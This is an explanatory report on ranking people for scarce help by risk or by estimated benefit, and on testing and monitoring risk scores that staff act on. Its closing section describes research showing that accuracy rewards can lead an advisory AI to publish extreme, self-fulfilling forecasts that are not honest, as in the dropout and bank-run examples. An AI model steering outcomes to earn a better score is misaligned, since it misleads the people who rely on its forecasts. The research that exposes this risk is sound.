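Statisticians often assume instead that help multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, where the odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Help that halves the odds lowers a 30% risk by 12 percentage points, a 60% risk by 17 and a 90% risk by only 8. The benefit is greatest at a risk of about 59%, so the rules rank people in the same order below that risk and in opposite orders above it.

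Only data on the effects of the help can show which pattern holds. In Kentucky, the effect of a letter requiring people to attend employment services was no larger for people with higher scores.

### High-risk people whom the help barely affects

American students must renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017, three community colleges of the City University of New York sent extra reminders by text and email to a randomly chosen half of 25,167 students who had not yet renewed. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) report in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* that 43% of the students who were sent extra reminders renewed by the priority deadline, compared with 37% of the others.

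The researchers then used the trial to estimate what would have happened if the colleges had reminded only half of the students, chosen by various rules.

| Students reminded | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| The half least likely to renew | Less than a third |
| A random half | One half |
| The half with the highest benefit, estimated by a flexible model | 68% (95% confidence interval 60 to 77%) |
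| The half with the highest benefit, estimated by a simple model | About 75% (67 to 84%) |

Reminding the students at highest risk did worse than reminding students chosen at random. Some of the students had dropped out since the autumn, and reminders had less effect on them. A text message also has only a weak influence, and Athey and colleagues think it works best on students who are already close to renewing. Reminding the students most likely to renew would have worked quite well, but without the trial nobody could have known whether to target students with high or low risk scores.

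The simple model started with a risk score, each student's predicted chance of renewing without a reminder, and assumed that reminders multiplied everyone's odds of renewing by the same factor. It therefore ranked students with middling chances first and those with low chances last. The flexible model, a causal forest, estimated the benefit directly by comparing similar students who did and did not get reminders, but its estimates were noisier. The causal forest did best in simulations where the benefit varied much more between students, so the simple model's advantage here may not hold elsewhere.

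Reminders are cheap, and Athey and colleagues found no sign that they put anyone off, so a college would probably remind everyone. The choice of rule matters more for expensive help, such as care managers for patients on Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (2026) reports fewer acute care visits when staff contacted patients in order of predicted benefit than in order of predicted risk. Ranking by risk tended to select people with several long-standing illnesses who were already often in hospital. Ranking by benefit selected more people with a new diagnosis or a refused insurance claim, whom a timely call might help. This was a cohort study without random assignment, so confounding could account for some of the difference.

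### How much extra should need count?

Events averted are a poor measure of success if some people need help more than others. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) studied the conflict between helping the most deprived people and helping those who would gain most, using data from a trial in western Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. The researchers used 16 facts about each of 4,749 households, such as its size and main possessions, to predict its consumption without the money and how much the money would raise it.

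One study of cash transfers compared the half of households that would be poorest without the money with the half that would gain most from it. A household could belong to both. Without the money, consumption per person was 45% lower in the poorest half than in the other half. But the money raised household consumption by 64% more in the half with the largest predicted gains. Larger households tended to gain more, perhaps because they could spare someone to start a business. The poorest households were more often headed by a very young person or an old one.

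On those averages, giving the money to the poorest half is better only if an extra shilling of consumption counts at least 1.64 times as much there. Economists often assume that extra money is worth half as much to someone who is twice as well off, which would make a shilling count about 1.8 times as much in the poorest half. The choice between the two halves would then be close.

A charity can do better than either rule by ranking households on predicted gain, weighted by how poor they are. Haushofer and colleagues found that, across the range of preferences they considered conventional, households chosen this way would include at least as many of those with the largest gains as of the poorest. In the published version (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025), they conclude that selecting on poverty alone is unattractive unless the donor's preferences are "extremely redistributive". This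 is a stronger case against selecting on poverty alone than for selecting on benefit alone.

The answer also depends on which outcome is measured. On an index of food security, based on questions such as how often people skipped meals, the poorest households gained more. Haushofer and colleagues point out that the index measures hardship per person, while every household received the same sum regardless of its size. When they used total food consumption instead, targeting the poorest households again conflicted with targeting those that would gain most. A charity that mainly wants to ensure nobody goes hungry could still reasonably prefer the index.

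In Cook County, Illinois, the scarce "help" was supervision that many defendants would rather avoid. The county gave judges a grid that recommended supervised release, with electronic monitoring, for people who scored as high risk for missing court or being arrested again. *Mind the Gap* (Zhou, 2023) reports that nobody seems to have used data to find the best thresholds for the grid. Liu and colleagues used the county's records to estimate how much supervision reduced missed court dates. The reduction was somewhat larger for people at higher risk, so choosing people by risk would partly select the same people as choosing those whom supervision would help most. But the reduction was also larger for white defendants than for Black and Hispanic defendants, and a single risk threshold doesn't account for that difference.

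These estimates are fairly weak evidence because judges chose whom to supervise, and Zhou's data on released defendants included their age, main charge and risk scores but not everything a judge might have noticed in court. Liu and colleagues do not think the analysis supports a firm policy recommendation.

The Cook County case also shows how a value judgement can enter a model as a number. In searching for better grids, Zhou counted a missed court date as 100 points of harm and supervising someone as 20. On that scale, supervision is worthwhile only if it lowers a person's chance of missing court by more than 20 percentage points. Anyone who thinks supervision is half as bad as a missed court date would require a drop of more than 50 points. With Zhou's weights, a revised grid reduced the worst-case gap in supervision between groups from 5.7 to 2.5 percentage points while keeping the share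 of people recommended for stricter supervision at about 18%. Liu and colleagues argue that officials who believe high-risk people deserve more scrutiny should defend that belief on moral grounds and not assume that the extra scrutiny is efficient.

### When a risk score beats an estimate of benefit

A benefit is the difference between two risks, so it is harder to estimate than either one. Suppose a trial has 200 people from group A and 200 from group B, and half of each group gets help. Help truly lowers risk by 5 percentage points in A and 15 in B. A's benefit would still look larger than B's by chance in about one in seven such trials. Comparing the people who got no help would show that A has the higher risk practically every time. To rank the groups by benefit as reliably as by risk, the trial would need about 16 times as many people.

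Now suppose that help lowers everyone's risk by a third, so A's risk falls by 20 points and B's by 10. Ranking by risk is then correct, but a trial of the same size would still show B benefiting more about one time in seven. A real model compares far more than two kinds of people, with fewer people of each kind.

Sharma and Wilder (*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, 2024) compared ranking people by risk with ranking them by estimated benefit, using data from five randomised trials. The trials covered grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, small school classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to gain somewhat more, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. Ranking by estimated benefit clearly beat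 ranking by risk only for small classes. For the grants and the sore throats, ranking by risk did at least as well.

Sharma and Wilder then simulated a far more accurate estimate of benefit by letting the ranking use each person's own outcome. Ranking by benefit now outperformed ranking by risk in all five trials, and usually still did so when they selectively removed data to imitate confounding. With 10% removed, ranking by risk became the better choice only if a policymaker valued a gain for someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 26 times as highly as the same gain for someone at the 25th percentile. With 35% removed, a ratio of about 1.6 was enough in the Indian trial.

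Sharma and Wilder conclude that the main obstacle to ranking by benefit is a lack of good data, more than confounding or a preference for helping the worst off. However, the simulation probably overstates the potential gains. It ranks people using their own outcomes, which are partly luck, so it favours people who happened to do well after treatment as well as those the treatment helped. Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that no real model could rank people this way.

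Research on blood pressure raises the same difficulty. SPRINT, a large American trial, found that intensive treatment reduced the risk of cardiovascular disease by 25% compared with standard treatment. If the reduction were 25% for everyone, doctors could start with the patients at highest risk. *Machine learning in hypertension* (2023), an editorial, describes how Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa fitted a causal forest to data from SPRINT and a second trial, ACCORD BP, to find patients who gained more than others. They estimated that choosing patients by benefit would do more good than the usual rule of treating people whose systolic blood pressure is 130 or higher.

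That rule is a weak comparison, because blood pressure is only one part of a person's risk. A 75-year-old smoker with a reading of 128 may be much more likely to have a heart attack than a healthy 50-year-old with a reading of 135. The study therefore doesn't show that ranking by benefit would beat a good risk score. There is also some doubt about how much the benefit varies. According to Inoue's review *The High-benefit Approach* (2025), the original SPRINT analysis found no significant differences between demographic groups. A later search of the data found that the effect among Black participants differed between those who lived alone and those who lived with others. A pattern found this way could easily be due to chance and needs checking in new patients.

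### Recommendations that caseworkers ignored

Zhou separates how often a recommendation changes the decision about a person from how much that change helps them. If supervision lowered a defendant's chance of missing court by 10 percentage points, but only one in five recommendations changed the judge's decision, recommending supervision would lower that chance by 2 percentage points on average.

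The employment pilot in the previous section took place in Switzerland in 2005. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes a system that predicted each jobseeker's employment prospects under each available programme, such as a language course or vocational training. In several employment offices, a randomly chosen half of the caseworkers could see the predictions. The sample included 35,390 jobseekers, according to J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*.

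Earlier research had suggested that Swiss caseworkers matched people to programmes no better than chance, so there seemed to be a lot of room for improvement. But caseworkers could ignore the predictions, and those who could see them chose much the same programmes as those who could not. The trial therefore doesn't show whether jobseekers would have done better if their caseworkers had followed the recommendations.

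Behncke and colleagues suggest that the caseworkers either ignored the system or trusted their own experience too much. Some may also have had goals other than employment, which would have made a prediction about employment of limited use to them. In a survey about clients with few qualifications, about 40% of caseworkers said their main goal was to improve the person's situation, 35% said lasting work and 25% said a quick return to work, although Swiss law put most weight on a quick return.

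Behncke and colleagues recommend giving caseworkers incentives to follow such a system, at least while it is on trial. They also warn that forcing caseworkers to follow it would waste what they know about their clients and could reduce their motivation. Canadian officials abandoned a similar system before it reached a field trial because of resistance from staff, who feared for their jobs, and worries about data security.

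### Choosing the rule before building the model

The strongest reason to rank by risk is the belief that people with the worst prospects have the first claim on help, even if it does less for them. More data on benefits would not refute that belief. People can also benefit less from help because they are disadvantaged. In Zhou's study of reminders to renew food benefits in the United States, targeting by estimated effect could create substantial gaps in access between white and nonwhite recipients. Such a service might do more good by making renewal easier than by changing whom it reminds.

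People at high risk of one event are not always the neediest. Rhode Island's score for unemployment claimants, for example, seemed to favour the highly educated. A service that wants to help the neediest people first should check that its score identifies them.

A service should decide whether to rank people by risk or by expected benefit before anyone builds a model, because the two rules require different data. A model of untreated risk can use existing records of people who went without help. A model of benefit usually needs a randomised trial, or causal assumptions of the kind described in the previous section. A service that starts with whatever records it already has will probably end up ranking by risk without anyone having decided to.

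The service can make this decision specific by stating which outcome it wants to prevent, what harm the help itself may do, and how much more an averted event should count for someone whose prospects are worse. In the example of the 100 places, serving group A averts 5 events and serving group B averts 15. The places should go to A if the service values one event averted in A more than three averted in B, and to B if it values that one event less.

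## How can a score be tested and monitored once people act on it?

A service that uses a score needs to know whether it improves people's outcomes and whether its predictions are still accurate. Suppose a hospital's score raises alerts for 100 of its 1,000 patients. Without the score, 40 of those 100 would have a dangerous event such as a cardiac arrest, and so would 20 of the other 900. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of the 40 events in the first group.

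Using the score reduces events from 60 to 40. Its accuracy measures how well the alerts identify people who would have had an event without the score. By that standard, 40% of the alerts were correct, and they identified 40 of the 60 events, or 67%. If doctors ignored every alert, the score would be just as accurate but would have no effect on the number of events.

A hospital needs to know a score's effect on outcomes to decide whether to buy it or turn it off, and its accuracy to decide whether to retrain it or move its threshold. If a score is accurate but has no effect on outcomes, the hospital should look at what doctors do with the alerts before paying for a better model.

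### Which comparison to make

| Design | What it measures | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise hospitals, offices or teams | The effect of having the score, including changes in how staff work | Before a wide launch, if there are enough sites |
| Launch at sites in random order | The same effect, once analysts allow for changes over time | When every site will get the score anyway |
| Withhold the score for random individuals | The effect of seeing a score in one case, and the score's accuracy when nobody sees it | When sites are few and withholding is acceptable |
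| Randomise only near the threshold | The effect of being just above the line | When the highest scorers must get a response |
| Compare before and after | The change in outcomes from all causes | When the score is already in use everywhere |

Randomising whole sites comes closest to the decision a health service faces, but it takes many more patients than randomising individuals. Patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information. The usual formula multiplies the number of patients needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per site and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between sites. With 100 patients per site and a ρ of 0.02, the trial needs about three times as many patients.

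The comparison sites should continue with whatever they would use without a score. Liu and colleagues note that this is often a manual rule that prioritizes certain categories of people.

In a staggered launch, most of the data without the score come from early months and most of the data with it from later ones. If deaths are falling everywhere, the fall will look like an effect of the score unless analysts compare sites within the same month. The design also can't separate the effect of the score from that of anything else introduced on the same day, which was the difficulty with PRISM and the paid reviews in Wales.

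A before-and-after comparison is much stronger if it includes similar sites that changed nothing over the same months. Evaluators also need to specify how the score is being used. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) describes four ways of using a score, each to be compared with care without one. Doctors either follow the recommendations strictly or modify them, and the hospital either delivers all the intended treatment or only what its constraints allow. Finding no effect in a hospital with a full intensive care unit is weak evidence about the same score's effect in a hospital with empty beds.

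### Withholding the score for some people

A trial that withholds the score for individuals can be smaller, because each doctor or team provides its own comparison. In the Colorado child-protection trial, which used this design, teams of social workers could consult the score for a random set of reported families, and they did so in at least 73% of those decisions (Grimon and Mills 2025, *Better Together?*). In the February 2026 version of the paper, with a sample of 4,681, injury admissions were 21% lower when the score was available, a smaller fall than the roughly 30% given earlier for this trial.

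The teams investigated the same share of families with or without the score, so the benefit seems to have come from better choices about which families to investigate. Checking the score's accuracy could not have revealed this.

But the same workers handled families with and without scores. If they learned from the scores to judge families without scores better, the trial would understate the benefit.

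Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a trial can mislead in either direction when it shows a decision maker the score for only some cases. Their example is a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a pretrial risk score only for even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might disregard a score that is missing half the time, and the trial would then understate the effect of showing it in every case. But a judge might also act on fewer warnings as the number of warnings grows, and a trial that shows only half of them would then overstate that effect.

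*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) tested for carry-over in this trial, which covered 1,891 cases on 274 dates, and found no significant evidence that showing the score in earlier cases affected the judge's later decisions. The test may have been too weak to detect a modest effect. It also relied on differences between hearing dates, so it could easily miss an effect if the judge had decided from the start to ignore a score shown in half the cases.

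### How staff change with use

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they keep using the algorithm.

| Doctors | Right decisions per 100 patients |
|---|---|
| Have never had alerts | 60 |
| Are seeing alerts for the first time | 75 |
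| Have had alerts for a year | 65 |
| Had alerts for a year and have just lost them | 55 |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, all of which can be read from this table:

- The *immediate effect* is the gain when doctors first see alerts, here 15 decisions per 100.
- The *habituation effect* is the further change with repeated use, here a loss of 10. Doctors may have started to ignore the alerts, or to follow them without thinking.
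- The *global effect* is the sum of those two, a gain of 5. It compares doctors who always have alerts with doctors who never do.
- The *skilling effect* compares doctors who have lost the alerts with doctors who never had them. Here it is a loss of 5, which suggests that the alerts have eroded the doctors' own judgement.

Suppose the hospital now hides the alerts for a random half of patients, and the doctors behave as the table's last two rows describe. The trial would measure a gain of 10, twice the real benefit of having alerts, because the doctors treating the comparison group have lost some skill.

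Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that can measure all four effects. Some doctors always have the algorithm, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered dates. The design needs many doctors, and the algorithm must stay the same throughout. With few doctors, or if only the global effect matters, it is more efficient to assign each doctor to have the algorithm either always or never.

### Testing near the threshold

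Some services cannot withhold help from the people at highest risk, but can randomise who gets it among people near the threshold. Kentucky's lotteries did this, and Wisconsin's dropout labels allowed a similar comparison without a lottery. Either method shows whether moving the threshold slightly would help, but not how the score affects people far from it.

Updating the score complicates this comparison because the same patient might be above the line under one version and below it under the next. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes calculating each patient's score under every version and comparing patients with similar scores on all of them. Updates can then help the analysis because they lead doctors to treat some patients but not others who are very similar. But if the model is updated too early or too often, it may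 fit random noise, and a single patient's outcome may influence later versions too much.

A hospital can't run a new trial for every model update. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) suggests using trials of earlier models to set upper and lower limits on a new model's effect. It assumes, among other things, that a correct prediction does more good, and a wrong one more harm, when it comes from a model that performs better overall. This would make sense if people rely more on a model they trust.

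### Measuring accuracy inside a trial

A trial of the response can also test the score. Suppose a hospital randomly chooses which discharged patients get a phone call meant to prevent readmission. The hospital can then use the patients who get no call to measure how well the score predicts readmission without one. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that hospitals often assign such help by a fixed rule, for example to everyone above 10 on a readmission index called LACE. Reweighting the records cannot then recover the score's accuracy, because every high scorer got help.

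Averaging the AUCs from the trial's two groups can favour the wrong score, although it uses more of the data. If a score gives high values to the people whom the calls help most, many of them will avoid readmission, and the score will look wrong about them. Chen and colleagues instead use estimates of each person's untreated risk and benefit to reweight the treated group so that it resembles what would have happened without treatment. In their tests, this chose the better of two models more reliably than using the control group alone.

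*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial designed to test both the accuracy of a risk score and the benefit of acting on it. Researchers randomly made one group eligible for extra outreach from a mental health centre, and chose people in that group at several levels of predicted risk to receive it. The other group got only the existing outreach, so its outcomes show how accurate the score is. Comparing the two groups at each level of risk shows who benefits from the extra outreach.

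Both of these trials withhold the response to the score. A trial that withholds only the score, as a hold-out set does, shows how accurately the score predicts outcomes under ordinary care, but not how accurately it predicts untreated risk.

### Correcting accuracy without a trial

Many hospitals will neither run a trial nor keep a hold-out set. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) show in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools in the Presence of Confounding* how these hospitals could still correct a score's accuracy figures if they know how much the score has changed the overall event rate.

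The hospital with 100 alerts recorded 40 events, 20 of them after an alert. Responding to the alerts prevented another 20, so there would have been 60 events without the score. The method assumes that the score affects care only through alerts, so the 20 events among patients without an alert would have happened anyway. The other 40 of the 60 must therefore be among patients with an alert.

| | In the records | Corrected |
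|---|---|---|
| Total events | 40 | 60 |
| Alerts followed by an event | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Events that followed an alert | 20 of 40 (50%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The general formulas are:

share of alerts that were right = P(D | A) − CE(M) ÷ P(A)

share of events caught = 1 − P(D and no alert) ÷ (P(D) − CE(M))

D is the event, A is an alert, and CE(M) is the model's effect on the event rate, here −20 in 1,000, or −0.02. The first formula gives 0.20 + 0.02 ÷ 0.10 = 0.40, and the second gives 1 − 0.02 ÷ 0.06 = 0.67. Among patients without an alert, the share who stay well (880 of 900) needs no correction.

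The same formulas work when a response causes events. In the invented lung disease case, doctors withheld treatment from 100 patients with high scores, and 80 died instead of 50. If those patients were among 1,000, CE(M) is +0.03, and excluding the 30 extra deaths lowers the share of correct alerts from 80% to 50%.

### What the hospital must already know

The difficult part is finding CE(M). Comparing the hospital's event rates before and after the launch would work only if nothing else had changed. Ansari and colleagues instead multiply the share of patients treated in each period by the treatment's average effect on treated patients, then take the difference between the two periods. Suppose doctors treated 20 in 1,000 patients before the launch and 100 in 1,000 after it, and treatment lowers a treated patient's risk by 25 percentage points. Treatment then prevented 5 events per 1,000 patients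 before the launch and 25 after it, so the score accounts for 20 of those 25.

The estimate of the treatment's effect must be free of confounding, and the hospital cannot check this from its own records. If the hospital wrongly estimated the effect at 12.5 points, it would conclude that 30% of alerts were right instead of 40%. The error grows with the number of extra treatments per alert. The error could be close to zero where capacity is fixed, as in an intensive care unit that is always full, if confounding distorts the estimates equally before and after the launch.

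CE(M) is also the effect of having the score, so a hospital that uses this method must start with an estimate of how much the score helps. It therefore can't use the corrected accuracy as evidence that the score helps.

The evidence for the method comes from simulations. Ansari and colleagues first took a real model of patient deterioration and altered the records as if doctors had acted on its alerts. The apparent AUC fell from 0.86 to as low as 0.24, although the model was as good as before. They then tested the correction on a million simulated patients treated by 100 simulated doctors. When the score raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected estimate of the share of alerts that were right was about 65% below the true value, while the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones.

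The method covers only outcomes that either happen or don't, and only scores that make one prediction per patient or hospital visit. That excludes the Epic sepsis model, which calculates a new score every 20 minutes. The formulas may also fail if doctors take the absence of an alert as reassurance and do less for those patients. Doctors did this in two of the simulated scenarios, and the estimates were still close to the true values, but the algebra does not guarantee that they will be.

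### Control charts

To detect when a score has started to go wrong, a hospital needs more than a single corrected figure. Factories have long used control charts for this kind of problem. One common kind keeps a running total of the differences between expected and actual results, and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. If a score predicts 20 events per 100 patients and 30 occur, the total grows by 10 with each 100 patients. A lower limit catches problems sooner but causes more false alarms.

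Treatment prompted by the score would distort such a chart. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses only untreated patients and compares predicted with observed risk among those with similar scores. Some of the researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the paper is not agency policy.

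This works under either of two assumptions. The first is that doctors choose treatment based only on the score and other recorded facts, so treated and untreated patients with the same score would have the same risk without treatment. The second is that doctors may also act on unrecorded facts, but the resulting bias stays constant. For example, suppose 25% of untreated patients with a score of 30% have always had events, because doctors spot and treat the sicker ones. If that rises to 35%, the chart can detect the 10-point increase even though neither figure is the true risk for everyone with that score.

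The chart works less well when doctors trust the score too much. If they treat nearly everyone with a score above 50%, hardly any untreated patients remain in that range. In simulations where the score became inaccurate mainly for high-risk patients, greater trust substantially delayed the alarm. Feng and colleagues suggest that hospitals may then need to collect extra data, for example by randomly withholding recommendations where this is ethical.

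They also applied the method to past records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart for a fixed version of the model raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change began in May. The pandemic had altered which patients had surgery, and the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The chart for a version retrained after every ten patients raised no alarm. The method can therefore detect an outside change in real data, but this did not test the harder problem of monitoring a model that doctors act on, because these doctors had not been responding to its predictions.

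Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared six monitoring charts in simulations of a hospital readmission score. The charts checked average accuracy, accuracy within chosen groups, or whether predictions were too extreme for any group, each using either ordinary records or data from randomly assigned follow-up appointments. A seventh chart, which ignored the effect of treatment, was the fastest to raise an alarm when risk changed for everyone but among the slowest in some other cases. It was fast in the first case partly because the score's apparent accuracy had already dropped when doctors began to use it.

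Checking for extreme predictions found problems most reliably. Random assignment helped only when the change affected patients who got the less common option, because it produced more data on them and less on everyone else. For this score, Feng and colleagues consider it reasonable to check for extreme predictions using ordinary records. This still assumes the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and readmission. Ansari and colleagues add that these charts signal a change but don't show its size.

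### Does the prediction affect the outcome at all?

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing for feedback before training or deploying a model. Their method, a form of intervention testing, randomly assigns each person a prediction of "yes" or "no" and compares the outcomes of the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to attribute to chance means that the predictions affect outcomes.

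They estimate how many people each group needs:

n = 3.84 × (2s − s²) ÷ (2d²)

Here s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates, d is the difference between them, and 3.84 is the cut-off for significance at the 5% level. For rates of 30% and 20%, n is about 144. For 30% and 29%, it is about 16,000. These numbers are too low for planning a study, because the formula puts the expected result exactly at the cut-off. The test would therefore miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time, the usual target, takes about twice as many people.

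Their real-data example comes from a Japanese fashion website that had randomly varied where items appeared on the page. They treated position as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome, and found a small effect for men and none for women. Even with samples of 100,000, they detected the men's effect only about half the time.

In a hospital, the method would mean telling doctors that randomly chosen patients are likely to die, which would be dangerous if they acted on it. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that such tests may be unethical, and suggest that it may be wrong to deploy a model if nobody can rule out subtle effects. The test can also miss effects that help some people and harm others, because these may cancel out. A positive result would not show that a real score helps, since a real score doesn't label people at random.

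### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

The FDA and Health Canada published guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices in 2021. Under these principles, developers should monitor how deployed models perform, manage the risks of retraining, and consider how well people and the model perform together. The FDA can also approve a maker's planned updates in advance if the maker sets out how it will test each one. Neither policy generally requires a trial of whether having the score improves patients' outcomes.

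The European Medicines Agency's 2024 paper on AI concerns the development and use of medicines. Hospital scores that count as medical devices come under separate European rules.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after launch to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement applies to a patrol forecast that learns from the arrests it prompts, but it does not clearly cover a fixed score that leads doctors to withhold treatment, because the score never changes. Article 72 requires makers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, but it does not explicitly require them to estimate what would have happened without the system.

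Reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose but don't set out what a hospital must prove. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies that develop or test prediction models, includes an item on how researchers handled any treatments that patients received. CONSORT-AI is a separate checklist for trials that measure the effect of using an AI system. Raji and Liu cite a 2022 review of 41 randomised trials of machine learning in health care, which found that researchers often failed to follow such standards.

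European rules also require makers to report serious incidents, including deaths, so monitoring covers outcomes as well as accuracy. But a death will be reported only if someone suspects that the system contributed to it, and people may not suspect this when a patient dies as the score predicted.

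## What should an advisory AI be rewarded for when people act on its answers?

A risk score fitted once to old records can change people's outcomes, but the fitting doesn't favour any particular effect, because everyone in the records had their outcome before the score existed. An *advisory AI* gives predictions or advice and leaves the action to people. Its developers may instead train it on the results of its own answers, making answers that earned a high reward more likely. If the answers change the outcomes that determine the reward, this training can favour an answer for its effect as well as its accuracy.

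*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this could happen without developers intending it. A system may search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. A system trained only on historical data may behave differently once it can detect that its answers affect events. Competition may also favour systems whose predictions came true for the wrong reasons.

Competition between ordinary risk scores can also favor harmful ones. A hospital that tried several scores and kept the one with the highest AUC in use might pick one like the radiotherapy score described earlier, whose AUC rose because more patients died.

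### How a reward for accuracy can favour extreme forecasts

Suppose an AI system forecasts the share of a group of pupils who will drop out of school. Teachers give up on pupils when the forecast is bad, so the share who actually drop out is 10% plus 0.8 times the published forecast. Without a forecast, 30% would drop out. The only forecast that comes true once published is 50%, since 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 50%.

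The developers reward the system for a low average squared error. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split this measure into two parts:

average squared error = (forecast − risk)² + risk × (1 − risk)

The first part is the forecast's own error. The second is how unpredictable the outcome is, which is greatest at a risk of 50%.

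| Published forecast | Actual risk | Forecast's own error | Unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The only forecast that matches the dropout rate it produces also has the largest total error. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are each wrong by ten percentage points, but their total error is smaller because they make the outcome easier to predict. Both earn the same reward, although 10 pupils in 100 drop out after a forecast of 0% and 90 in 100 drop out after a forecast of 100%.

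How developers pursue accuracy determines whether a system ends up at an extreme. If they repeatedly retrain it on the latest outcomes, its forecasts rise from 30% and settle at 50%. If they try slightly different forecasts and keep whichever produces the lower error, a forecast that starts at 45% drifts down to 0% and one that starts at 55% rises to 100%. The second method leads to a performatively optimal model, as described in an earlier section.

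The table compares this reward with four alternatives.

| What earns the reward | Answer in the school example | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on actual outcomes | 0% or 100% | Recorded outcomes | It favours outcomes that are easy to predict |
| Accuracy when nobody saw the answer | 30% | Answers hidden at random | The answer describes a world without the forecast |
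| Accurate forecasts for each action | A risk for each thing teachers might do | Outcomes under every action | Nobody can check forecasts for actions not taken |
| Good outcomes | 0% | An agreed measure of a good outcome | It favours any answer that works, true or false |
| One predictor that serves many later goals | A risk for each forecast the school might publish | Data in which chance decided the action | People may choose a bad goal |

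### What a better scoring rule can fix

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a reward. It is strictly proper if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts can't affect outcomes. Squared error and the logarithmic score used in the basic training of language models are both strictly proper. Switching to the logarithmic score would not solve the school's problem, because the best-scoring forecasts would be about 4%, which would lead to a risk of 13%, and about 96%, which would lead to a risk of 87%.

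Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation when forecasts affect outcomes, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once the forecast is public. They prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where the only honest forecast doesn't get the best score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest.

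A forecast's influence on the outcome need not be strong for squared error to reward an inaccurate forecast. Suppose the actual risk is 20% plus 0.4 times the forecast. The honest forecast is 33%, because it produces a risk of 33%, but expected squared error is lowest for a forecast of 0%, which produces a risk of 20%. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of five numbers. These cases were artificial, so the figure doesn't indicate how large the errors would be in a hospital or a school.

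For forecasts with only two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one, provided there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. But these rules make the stakes extremely uneven, so a human expert might stand to gain or lose millions of dollars when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. An AI system trained this way could be much worse at forecasting probabilities near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap between the best-scoring forecast and an honest one arbitrarily small.

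When a forecast affects the outcome, a rule that rewards only honest forecasts may still allow several. In one example, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the system published a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the actual probability of a run would match it. The expected squared error is 0.09 for the 10% and 90% forecasts and 0.24 for the 60% forecast. Rewarding low squared error therefore favours 10% and 90% equally, although the first leaves the bank fairly safe and the second leaves it close to collapse.

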